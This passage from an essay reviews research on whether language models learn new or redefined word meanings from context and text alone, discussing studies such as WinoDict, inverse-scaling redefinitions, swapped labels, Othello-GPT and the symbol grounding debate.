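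A more recent paper, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), looks at where such mechanisms come from. Li and Webb trained small networks to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. If the tokens were words, the network should continue "sun moon" with "moon" after seeing "cat dog dog", but with "sun" after seeing "cat dog cat". A network could memorise particular tokens, or it could represent the roles A and B in the patterns ABB and ABA. To find out which, they changed the internal representation of one role into that of the other and counted how often the answer changed to match.

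Li and Webb found that variety in the training data also determined whether networks developed binding tags. With 200 training examples they almost never did, and with 100,000 they always did. A larger vocabulary and more rules had similar effects. If each token had only ever played one role in training, the networks relied on that and mostly didn't develop the mechanism. Even plain networks without attention learned to represent roles, although Li and Webb had expected the transformer's design to matter.

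If this holds for large models, it would help explain why they can use new words. Their training text contains a huge number of words in similar kinds of sentence, so a method that works for any word is more useful than one limited to particular words. It also counts against the idea that a model handles "drell" by changing a word in a memorised sentence.

### Does the model just substitute a word it knows?

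A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the model hasn't learned a new word. Perhaps it treats "plest" as another way of writing "fear" and uses it as it would use "fear".

WinoDict is open to this objection because its definitions came from existing English words, as Eisenschlos and colleagues pointed out. They also found that when the information came after the sentence, PaLM did better with a synonym than with a definition (88.4% against 78.6% on the Winograd puzzles), which is what we'd expect if it was looking for a word to substitute. But when the information came first, as it does when someone tells us what a word means, PaLM did only slightly better with synonyms on the Winograd puzzles (74.1% against 72.2%) and slightly worse with them on the WinoGrande ones.

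Eisenschlos and colleagues also wrote 20 puzzles around meanings that have no single English word. One came from the Spanish "estrenar", to wear something for the first time. PaLM got 76% of these right, about the same share as before, and they concluded that it probably wasn't just looking up a synonym. I don't think the puzzles can show that. In one, somebody either loves or hates her new dress and can't wait to "estrene" it. Substituting "wear" gives the right answer, even without the part about the first time.

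Many of the other examples have the same problem. GPT-3 could have written its Burringo sentence knowing only that a Burringo is a car. Even "She drelled three letters to her landlord before she finally phoned him" makes sense if "drelled" is replaced with "wrote". Asking whether the landlord received the letters would be more informative. The correct answer is no, but someone who thinks "drell" just means "write" would have no reason to give it.

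Hewitt and colleagues' results are harder to explain by substitution. They asked Gemma for synonyms of each new word and used those synonyms in its place. The best synonym for each word moved the model's behaviour only 39% of the way to the training examples on average, compared with 92% for the new word. One of the stranger synonyms was "lack", which Gemma suggested for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" did make its answers much shorter. If the new words were only aliases for ordinary ones, we'd expect a good synonym to work about as well. But Gemma may have missed better synonyms, and training can give an embedding values that no English word has.

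Longer descriptions did much better, at 83%. So substitution might still be the right account if the model can substitute a whole phrase. That is a much weaker claim, because a definition is supposed to give a phrase that can replace the word.

Experiments with pictures suggest the same conclusion. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), researchers taught new names for objects to models that take both images and text. The models used the new names most for unfamiliar objects and least for objects that already had a name. A model that could only treat a new name as an alias should have had the most trouble with unfamiliar objects, which had no name it could link to the new one. But such a model could have linked the new name to a description. The models' lower use of new names for familiar objects isn't evidence against aliasing either, because a model may know that "dax" means "cup"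 and still prefer to say "cup".

So the evidence is against the view that a model always substitutes a single familiar word for the new one, but it could still be substituting a phrase. If so, it would still have to recognise that the definition makes two expressions equivalent, apply that equivalence for the rest of the conversation, and fit the new word to the grammar of each sentence. People do much the same with a word they have just looked up. But the model would then understand "drell" only as well as it understands "write" and "send", so its ability to learn the word gives no reason to change their mind to someone who thinks it understands no words at all.

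## Giving a familiar word a new meaning

A sentence containing "drelled" can sound right even if the model made little use of the definition. A familiar word makes this easier to detect, because a model that ignores the new definition will use the old meaning and often give a different answer. One test item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, but a model that ignores the redefinition will answer 3. The invented words in WinoDict had no old meaning to compete with the new one, but π appears in a great many of the texts a model is trained on, and in nearly all of them it begins with 3.

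The item comes from a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. It is one of a set of 1,244, each with two possible answers. People who checked a sample agreed with the intended answer every time. But in every series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series it did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suspected that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly and so relied on them more.

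The strongest models no longer have this problem. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used the same items and found that GPT-6-astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%. When they removed the redefinition, both models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the items, so they hadn't just been picking the odder answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new definition on only 63.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

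These scores don't show how the new meaning overrides the old one, or whether the old one still has some influence. Most research on these questions has used smaller models.

### Examples with the wrong labels

Early studies changed the meaning of words through examples, without stating a definition. A prompt for sorting film reviews, for instance, might show 16 reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in such prompts with random ones. They tested six models, each used in two ways, on up to 26 datasets, and scores fell by no more than five percentage points for nearly all the models. The examples still helped, because they showed the model which labels were available, what the texts were like and how to set out the answer. The models seemed to rely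 on what they had already learned about words like "positive", rather than learning from the examples which label went with which text.

Random labels don't offer a new meaning to learn, though. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels instead in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, so that every positive review in the prompt was marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". They still scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the swap would score low. The score of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where reversing every answer would have brought it to 9.7%. Small models hardly changed their answers.

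Larger models were better at following Wei and colleagues' swapped labels but worse at following McKenzie and colleagues' redefinitions. Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples of each label, while McKenzie and colleagues gave a single instruction. Both results make sense if larger models hold on to usual meanings more firmly but also learn more from repeated examples.

Versions of PaLM that had further training in following instructions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but worse at following swapped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on tasks whose labels were arbitrary symbols restored their ability to follow swapped labels, even though the training didn't include any.

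*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) corrected both earlier accounts by examining the probabilities that models gave to each label as well as their final answers. Measured by these probabilities, random labels almost always did harm, and the harm grew with the number of examples. Swapped labels affected smaller models, contrary to Wei and colleagues' report. But even the larger models stayed less certain with swapped labels than with ordinary ones, and the gap levelled off as the number of examples grew. The models learned the labels "A" and "B" equally well whichever one stood for "positive", and faster than they learned swapped labels. This suggests that the old meanings held them back.

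Later studies mostly agree that models can follow swapped labels to some extent. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that larger models follow them more. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even small models without attention could learn swapped labels on some tasks.

Krishna Kumar (2025) disagrees, arguing in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot swap the meanings of their labels at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. In a more informative result, 52.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers about one set of film reviews followed the swap after eight swapped examples. Guessing would give about the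 same figure, so the examples had disrupted the old use of the labels without establishing the new one.

It isn't obvious that a model should follow swapped labels. A person who sees 16 glowing reviews marked "negative" may well decide that someone made a mistake. An explicit definition removes this doubt.

### Interference from the old meaning

In the Stroop task, a classic psychology experiment, people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the colour of the ink. They understand the rule and usually answer correctly, but more slowly than when the word is unrelated to colour. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) used a similar comparison to measure how much a word's old meaning interferes with a new definition.

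In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only that glossary. "Forest" is the right answer and "hospital" is the lure. A neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with a word such as "class", which has no strong link to either answer, and leaves everything else the same. For each prompt, Wang calculates a margin:

margin = ln P("forest" | prompt) − ln P("hospital" | prompt)

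A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally probable, and each additional point makes "forest" about 2.7 times as probable relative to "hospital". These are the results for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct:

| Word defined as "forest" | Margin | "Forest" compared with "hospital" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 8.03 | about 3,000 times as probable |
| class | 16.78 | about 19 million times |
| average of six neutral words | 16.64 | about 17 million times |

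Interference is the average neutral margin minus the margin for the familiar word, here 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61. The model still strongly prefers "forest" when the word is "doctor", so a test that recorded only its answers would not detect the interference.

The full study used 176 redefinitions, each worded in four ways, and tested 11 versions of open models from four families. Average interference was positive in all 11 and ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so "doctor" is an unusually strong example. Interference was smallest when a word was redefined as its opposite, as in "small means big" (1.16 on average), and largest for arbitrary pairs like "doctor" and "forest" (3.97).

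Wang also measured how much each model preferred the lure when the prompt contained no redefinition. A stronger preference predicted more interference, except among the opposites. This is good evidence that the interference comes from the old association. We can't infer much from it about how well the model grasps the new meaning, because the definition contains the word "forest" and a model could get the answer by repeating it.

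To find out what would remove the interference, Wang used activation patching. A model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each word it reads. Wang ran the neutral prompt, copied some of its activations into a run of the conflict prompt, and checked how much of the lost margin came back:

recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

A recovery of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the whole margin. The experiment used only opposites and five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For "small means big", with "tiny" as the lure, the patch covered three places: "small" in the definition, "big" in the definition, and "small" in the question. Average recovery was between 0.92 and 1.06 in each model. The best two-place patch covered both appearances of "small", but it recovered less, between 0.59 and 0.89.

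The benefit from the two "small" patches is less surprising, since they bring in activations from a neutral word. But "big" is the same word in both prompts, and only its context differs. When Wang took the activations for this word from a different redefinition, recovery fell in all 142 cases. The raw scores the model gives each answer help explain why. In Gemma-2-2B, the full patch lowered the lure's score by 3.72 on average and left the right answer's almost unchanged. The mismatched activations lowered the lure's score more, by 6.02, but they lowered the right answer's by 8.04.

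So to follow the new definition, the model has to keep enough support for the new answer as well as suppress the old association. It is less certain that this support comes from a link between "small" and "big", because the mismatched activations usually came from a different word, and this alone could have impaired the model's performance.

All of these models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters. Interference tended to be lower in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, so it may be lower still in the strongest ones. We can't tell from GPT-6-astra's 99.8% score, because a model can choose the right answer even when the old meaning reduces the margin.

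Wu and Xiao's other experiments show how much frontier models rely on usual meanings when they can't see a definition. They made up vocabularies for a trading desk and a group of restaurants, then asked multiple-choice questions without giving the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. A person would have trouble with these questions too, because the questions don't give the special meanings. Adding short definitions based on the source reduced GPT-6-astra's errors across all the questions from 18.2% to 1.8%.

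Definitions helped less with real contracts. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit, and GPT-5.6-terra wrongly concluded that a distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly after seeing the definition. Across 1,500 such questions, though, definitions raised its accuracy only from 78.7% to 84.0%, because 163 wrong answers became right but 83 right answers became wrong. Some of the questions may be flawed. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from the study, most of them already in dispute, and found that 14 were invalid or poorly supported by the source.

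### When later sentences go against the definition

People often learn what a word means partly from a definition and partly from how others use it. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested what a model does when the two disagree. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one common word as if it were another, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. For example, the model had to read "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Averaged over all the pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

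They then put another sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, without explaining why. The effect of this added sentence depended on how it related to the instruction. The table applies their four conditions to this example.

| Sentence after the instruction | How it relates to "letter means mouse" | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs." | Uses "letter" for a mouse, as instructed | Almost none; "letter" stays ahead |
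| "The mouse came in a sealed envelope." | Uses "mouse" for a letter, the reverse of the instruction | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "The mouse eats crumbs." | Uses the ordinary word for a mouse | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "The letter came in a sealed envelope." | Uses "letter" in its ordinary sense | "Letter" becomes less probable, but "mouse" gains little |

Without the redefinition, the extra sentence had very little effect. The model was therefore in some way combining the sentence with the earlier instruction, not just copying the latest use of a word.

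People also reinterpret earlier remarks in light of later ones, so this may not be a failure to follow instructions. Goworek and Dubossarsky describe someone who says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left. The listener may reasonably conclude that the speaker no longer wants tea. Similarly, someone who announces that "letter" means "mouse" and then writes about a mouse eating crumbs may have abandoned the new usage.

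A more basic problem is that the experiment tells the model how to interpret "letter" but tests which word it produces. A person who agrees to read "letter" as "mouse" hasn't agreed to call mice letters, and could properly say that the cat chased a mouse. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this. They also tried other wordings on 56 pairs, including one that told the model to change how it interpreted the words but not how it produced them, and found the same general pattern. The results show that a later sentence can change which word this model produces, but they are weak evidence about what it takes the words to mean. They also come from one fairly small model.

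### New relations between old words

A model may also pick up new relations between familiar words when nobody states them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a square grid. They made a long list by starting at one word and repeatedly moving to a neighbour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the list, and it had to continue with a word that neighboured the list's last word on the grid.

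The model's internal representations of the words formed a recognisable grid when the list was long enough. In a similar experiment with a ring, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest. By a later layer, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had placed them.

To check that this wasn't an accident of how they drew the pictures, Park and colleagues calculated a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

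E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over pairs of words i and j that are neighbours on the grid

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that represents word i, and the bars give the distance between two such lists. If "apple" and "sand" are neighbours and the distance between them shrinks from 5 to 2, their contribution to E falls from 25 to 4. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model became much better at choosing valid neighbours. The researchers also calculated how accuracy would rise if the model only repeated neighbours it had already seen, and the actual accuracy curve had a different shape.

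Words sometimes kept their old meanings. The model's representations of the days of the week already form a ring in the usual order. When Park and colleagues arranged the days in a different ring, the usual one remained the most prominent pattern in the representations, and the new one appeared alongside it. The model still learned to follow the new order well.

On some theories, what a word means depends on its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference and its relations to other concepts. These theories inspired Park and colleagues, whose results show that context can change such relations inside a model. But being next to "sand" on a grid is a very limited role for "apple", and it supports none of the inferences we usually make about apples, such as that they grow on trees.

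A role should also be useful for more than continuing the list. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in open models it was mostly not useful for anything else. The models usually continued the list correctly when it began their own reply. They did much worse when the same list was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply, although the internal map was about equally good in both cases.

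In a harder task, the models saw the list and then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it, and had to apply the rule to another word. Even on the smaller grid, open models got only about 40% right. Some got more than 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so their main difficulty was using a map they had worked out themselves.

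GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could reason in writing before they answered, did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini did almost perfectly when it was given the coordinates. Stronger models have since replaced both, and newer models may not have this problem. Still, Gemini could do much more with an arrangement that someone had described than with one it had to infer from how the words were used.

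Researchers also disagree about how much of this involves a map, since a model could do much of the task by copying. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two arrangements of the words. With some mixtures, the model represented both arrangements at once, in separate parts of its internal space, which copying recent steps wouldn't easily explain. Patching activations in late layers also transferred the model's preference for one arrangement almost completely. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that models probably infer the structure and copy recent steps in parallel.

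### Whether interference counts against understanding

A sceptic could say that someone who understood the new definition would simply apply it, so this interference shows that the model is only associating words. On this view, the definition gives "doctor" a temporary link to "forest", the older link to "hospital" remains, and the model's answer depends on which link is stronger.

But people don't simply apply it either. People doing the Stroop task understand what they have to do, and the printed word still interferes with their answers, so interference doesn't rule out understanding. Park and colleagues also point to brain-imaging studies in which people saw sequences of pictures generated by similar walks, and their brains formed a structured representation of the hidden arrangement.

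The Stroop effect is usually measured as a delay and Wang's as a change in probability, so we can't say whether the model's interference is larger than a person's. None of these studies gave people the same redefinitions. Wang calls the analogy methodological, and also notes that people often change their minds less than new evidence warrants, which can be sensible when the evidence is uncertain. A definition isn't uncertain. If a document's glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", that is what the word means there, and a reader who gives some weight to the usual meaning is making a mistake. That would be a reason to call interference a flaw in people as well as in models.

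The old association shouldn't disappear either. A reader who no longer connected doctors with hospitals after finishing the document would have lost something. Santoro and colleagues' trait of malleability requires that a meaning can change, but not that the earlier one vanish. A model should answer using the new meaning where the definition applies, and only there. The best models now come very close to this on McKenzie and colleagues' items.

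Those items are easy, though. To give the first digit of π after someone has redefined it as 462, a model only has to look at the number in the prompt. A harder question is whether the circumference of a circle is still π times its diameter. The answer is no, because the new definition changes what the symbol stands for but doesn't change circles. A model that answered yes would have accepted the new value of π without understanding what it means to redefine a symbol.

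## Whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A definition explains a new word using familiar ones. The definition of "drell" helps people because they already know what writing and sending are, usually from having done both. A language model has encountered "write" and "send" only in text, among other words it has also encountered only in text.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a similar predicament in 1990. Suppose someone who knows no language at all has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a string of characters and finds a longer string. Looking up its parts leads to more strings, and eventually back to ones the learner has already seen. A Chinese speaker can tell that the first entry means "horse" and that its definition mentions an animal people ride, but the learner has only shapes that lead to other shapes.

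The symbol grounding problem, as Harnad named it, is how the symbols in a machine can mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. Harnad raised it about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, and hoped that combining them with neural networks would solve it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a version of the problem also arises for language models, although these compute with lists of numbers.

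In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad denies that ChatGPT understands. He argues that we can learn some words from other words, but only after we have connected enough words directly to things through our senses and movements. ChatGPT has no such connections. Harnad adds that nobody really understands how it does so well without them.

Most text records people using words to tell each other things, and a learner might get more from that than from dictionary definitions. Researchers disagree about how much more.

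### The argument from form

The best-known case against comes from two linguists, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The argument of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"), goes roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between form, the observable side of language, and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
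3. Nobody can work out a relation from one side of it alone.
4. So a model that learns only from form can't learn meaning.

"Climbing towards NLU" defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. M contains each pair of an expression and an intent it can be used to convey. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the intent of getting someone to open a window. The paper defines understanding as recovering the intent from the expression.

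Conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever an expression occurs, helps a listener work out what a speaker intends, but it isn't enough on its own. Bender and Koller borrow the example "Never ask two China trips to the same party." A listener who knows every word still has to realise that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. An intent can also be about something other than a physical object, such as a bank account or a world that exists only in the speaker's imagination.

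Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

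Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. But B used to send compliments when A wrote about similar-sounding things, so the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that someone meant it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this kind of assumption "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

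Finally a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. B never faced such a request, and answering it takes some idea of what sticks and bears are like. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus's reply would reveal that it isn't B, if A survived long enough to notice.

### What a good answer about the bear would prove

Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In one of its answers, A should punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait until the bear has gone and then give her all the sticks. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six, ten and five. They argued that no model trained purely on text could do such sums.

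That prediction failed almost immediately. In 2020, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. A current chatbot will also give A sensible advice about the bear, telling her not to run, to make herself look large, and to keep the longer stick pointed at the bear if she has to fight.

This doesn't refute the argument, for two reasons. First, the octopus had read only the small talk of two people, whereas a chatbot's training text includes advice on bears by people who have met them. The chatbot could be reusing that advice much as the octopus reused B's compliments. Second, today's chatbots have had post-training, often on pictures as well as text, so they don't learn only from form. Bender and Koller exempt such systems because they accept that a model could learn some meaning from data that connect words with something else.

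Still, they did expect a difference in behaviour. They wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and that the octopus's use of language would eventually diverge from that of someone who understood it. GPT-3's sums are a small piece of evidence against this. Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation suggests how they might respond to more such evidence. They write that if a model could translate accurately after reading only separate, untranslated texts in two languages, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but perhaps it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone can treat any success this way, but then behaviour no longer counts for or against the argument, which has to rest entirely on its premises.

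The third premise is weaker than it looks. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but never shown a program running. They think asking this model for a program's output would be ridiculous. Colleagues pointed out that the code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, for example that double(4) should equal 8. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

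It isn't clear why developers would have to do anything beyond ordinary training for a model to learn what "double" means. A model that has worked out what the word does will predict the result of doubling 4 better than one that hasn't, so ordinary training should favour working it out. Everyday text also contains passages that work like unit tests, such as a story in which a girl with three apples picks five more and goes home with eight.

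But the reply works for Java because a program's inputs and outputs can be typed. The word "coconut" refers to a physical object, so the reply shows at most that text can teach the meaning of arithmetic, programs and other things that can themselves be written down.

### Meaning as the part a word plays

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue against the first premise, that meaning connects language to something else. They think a word gets most of its meaning from its conceptual role, its place among other concepts.

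Piantadosi and Hill give the example of "postage stamp". We could imagine stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so our concept can't come from acquaintance with them. What they have in common is roughly that you pay for one and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. We also reason about things that don't exist. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that if there were a King of San Francisco, he would live in the Presidio, a former army base. And many people can use the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration, without being able to say what force or mass ultimately is.

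They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming that reference fixes meaning. This is a fair criticism of the octopus story, in which the octopus fails because it couldn't pick out a coconut. It isn't quite fair to Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which allows intents about abstract and imaginary things, so the King of San Francisco is not a counterexample. The main disagreement is about whether relations between concepts can be enough for meaning if the concepts aren't about anything.

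If meaning depends on roles, text is good evidence of them, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Colour is a fairly clean test, since a text-only model has never seen any. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour (red is 255, 0, 0). GPT-3 then did well at giving the codes for other colour names. It must already have learned roughly how the colours are related, and used the examples to match these relations to the numbers.

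But a matching structure is easy to find. Three houses in order of height match three children in order of age, but the houses don't represent the children. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and that something besides coherence has to determine which one fits our world. Left and right are an example. In a mirror image of the Earth, most people would write with the hand we call left, and clocks would run the other way. If its inhabitants also used "left" for our right and "clockwise" for our anticlockwise, they could write the same books that we do. A reader who had only the books couldn't tell which world they described.

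That makes it hard to get truth conditions, which specify how things would have to be for a sentence to be true, out of roles. "The door is on the left" is true of different doors in the two worlds, although "left" plays the same role in both sets of books. Millière and Buckner list this difficulty among the standard objections to the theory. Another is holism. Piantadosi and Hill note that when credit cards appeared, the concept of payment changed a little, and so did the concept of a postage stamp, because people could now buy stamps with a card. They count this in the theory's favour. But if every change in the network alters the meaning of everything connected to it, then two people who disagree about credit cards don't mean quite the same thing by "stamp", and it becomes hard to say what they are disagreeing about.

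Models may also lack conceptual roles in the required sense. Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill draw on, counted the links from perception to concepts and from concepts to action as part of a concept's role. A text-only model has neither kind of link in any ordinary way. Piantadosi and Hill answer that meaning comes in degrees. People meant something by "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and chemistry enriched a concept they already had. Learning how water looks and feels could likewise enrich the concept a model already has from text. They treat reference as an optional part of a role, important for some words but not others.

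This seems right for "justice", and for "and" and "or", whose meaning is arguably just their role. It is less convincing for "coconut". A speaker who knew everything that can be said about coconuts but couldn't recognise one would be missing a fairly central part of the word's meaning.

### Predicting moves and representing a board

Millière and Buckner report that Titus (2024) explains what language models do by their sensitivity to statistics and sees no need to credit them with sensitivity to meaning. Training rewards only correct predictions, but that doesn't mean predicting tokens is all a trained model does. Keeping track of whatever produced the text may be a good way to predict it, and we have to find out by experiment whether a given model does this.

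To do that, we need to know what would count as success. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for an internal state to represent something:

- It carries information about that thing. Take a model completing "The keys to the cabinet". To find out whether it registers that the subject is plural, researchers train a probe, a simple program that tries to read "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is there.
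- The system uses the information. A model might carry it and do nothing with it. Researchers therefore erase it, leave the rest alone as far as they can, and check whether the model starts to choose the wrong verb. In one such study it did.

Representing something also requires being able to get it wrong. Suppose flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally bees do too. If the state represented whatever triggered it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be mistaken. To say that the frog has mistaken a bee for a fly, we need a reason to think the state is supposed to respond to flies. Many philosophers find that reason in the state's history. It exists because responding to flies got the frog's ancestors fed.

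The best-known test of a model used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that they could use simple probes to read the colour of each square's disc from the model's activations.

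They also tested whether the model used this information. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row. The researchers changed the model's activations to encode a different colour for one square, but left the transcript the same. The model's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board.

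This makes Titus's kind of explanation look incomplete, at least for Othello. Someone who knew that the activations encoded a board could easily predict the effect of the change, while someone who knew only which moves tend to follow which would have had trouble. The model may still be responding to statistical patterns in the transcripts.

The result also counts against Bender and Koller's third premise where the subject matter is abstract, since nobody showed the model a board. It counts for much less with physical objects such as coconuts, because no amount of text determines what a coconut looks like in the way that a list of moves completely determines where the discs are.

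Later studies, from 2024, suggest that Othello-GPT computes the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one consistent method. These heuristics are local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that the model plans by playing out future moves. Neither finding undermines the causal test, because a state can carry information and guide behaviour even if a messy process produced it. But they do suggest that the model has less than a full understanding of the game. According to Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, researchers still disagree about whether models trained on ordinary text make similar use of structures in the real world.

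### Where a model's mistakes could come from

Ordinary prediction has the wrong standard of error for representing the world, because a prediction is correct if it matches the text, even when the text is false. Suppose most of the training text wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. A model that completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" would be predicting correctly. Its answer would be a mistake only if something made its correctness depend on the facts about Australia.

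Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training can do this. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two requirements for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal relation to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the first requirement. It carries information about fire because fire causes it, but that isn't its function, and it can't be wrong about fire.

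Text provides the causal relation at second hand. The world affects people, people write about it, and the model learns from what they wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us have never been anywhere near enriched uranium and rely on what others tell us, yet we can think about it. (Whether a model's words refer to things because of such chains is a separate question, on which philosophers have theories of their own.)

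The selection happens when developers reward a model for accurate answers. "Sydney" now counts as an error because of a fact about Australia. Internal states that help the model give true answers tend to survive the training because they carry information about the world. The two philosophers argue that these states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information, and that they misrepresent the world when they lead to a false answer. They also suggest that prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains such as board games.

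One worry is that raters reward what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney". Perhaps training selects for states that track what raters will accept, and the model is like a frog whose brain state was only ever supposed to respond to flies or bees. Even if the raters are right, the model's connection to the world seems merely derived from theirs.

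A model's states may be about the world even if they got that connection from the people who rated its answers. A child who learns the capital of Australia from a teacher's corrections borrows in much the same way, and still has a belief about Australia. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to be about something from whether it is about it, and they accept that people are part of the answer to the first question. Their argument is persuasive where raters check the facts, because the facts then help to explain which answers get rewarded. It is much less persuasive where raters mostly respond to confident wording. Some rewards avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a reward for writing a program that passes its tests. So whether a model's states are correct might depend on the world for some subjects and only on its raters for others.

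Harnad could still object that people who learn about uranium from books have handled plenty of other things, whereas a text-only model has learned everything from words. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this is a substantial difference, but they doubt that sensory data would remove it. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect the word "coconut" with the look, weight and taste of coconuts in great detail, but only through other people's contact with them. If second-hand contact disqualifies a text-only model, it should disqualify this one too.

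They conclude that a model's states can be about the world even if the model has no pictures or body, and that having them wouldn't be enough. A camera or a robot arm makes a difference only if training selects internal states for the information they carry. This now happens in some robots trained on images, language and records of their own movements. Some of their internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

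One reader of their 2026 summary objected that this standard is too easy to meet. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until the controllers' internal states guide them to the right result, and nobody thinks such a controller grasps the meaning of anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, because they don't claim that a state with content requires a mind, or that a model with such states understands language. Their argument is therefore compatible with Harnad's view that ChatGPT doesn't understand a word.

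## Drawing pictures from captions

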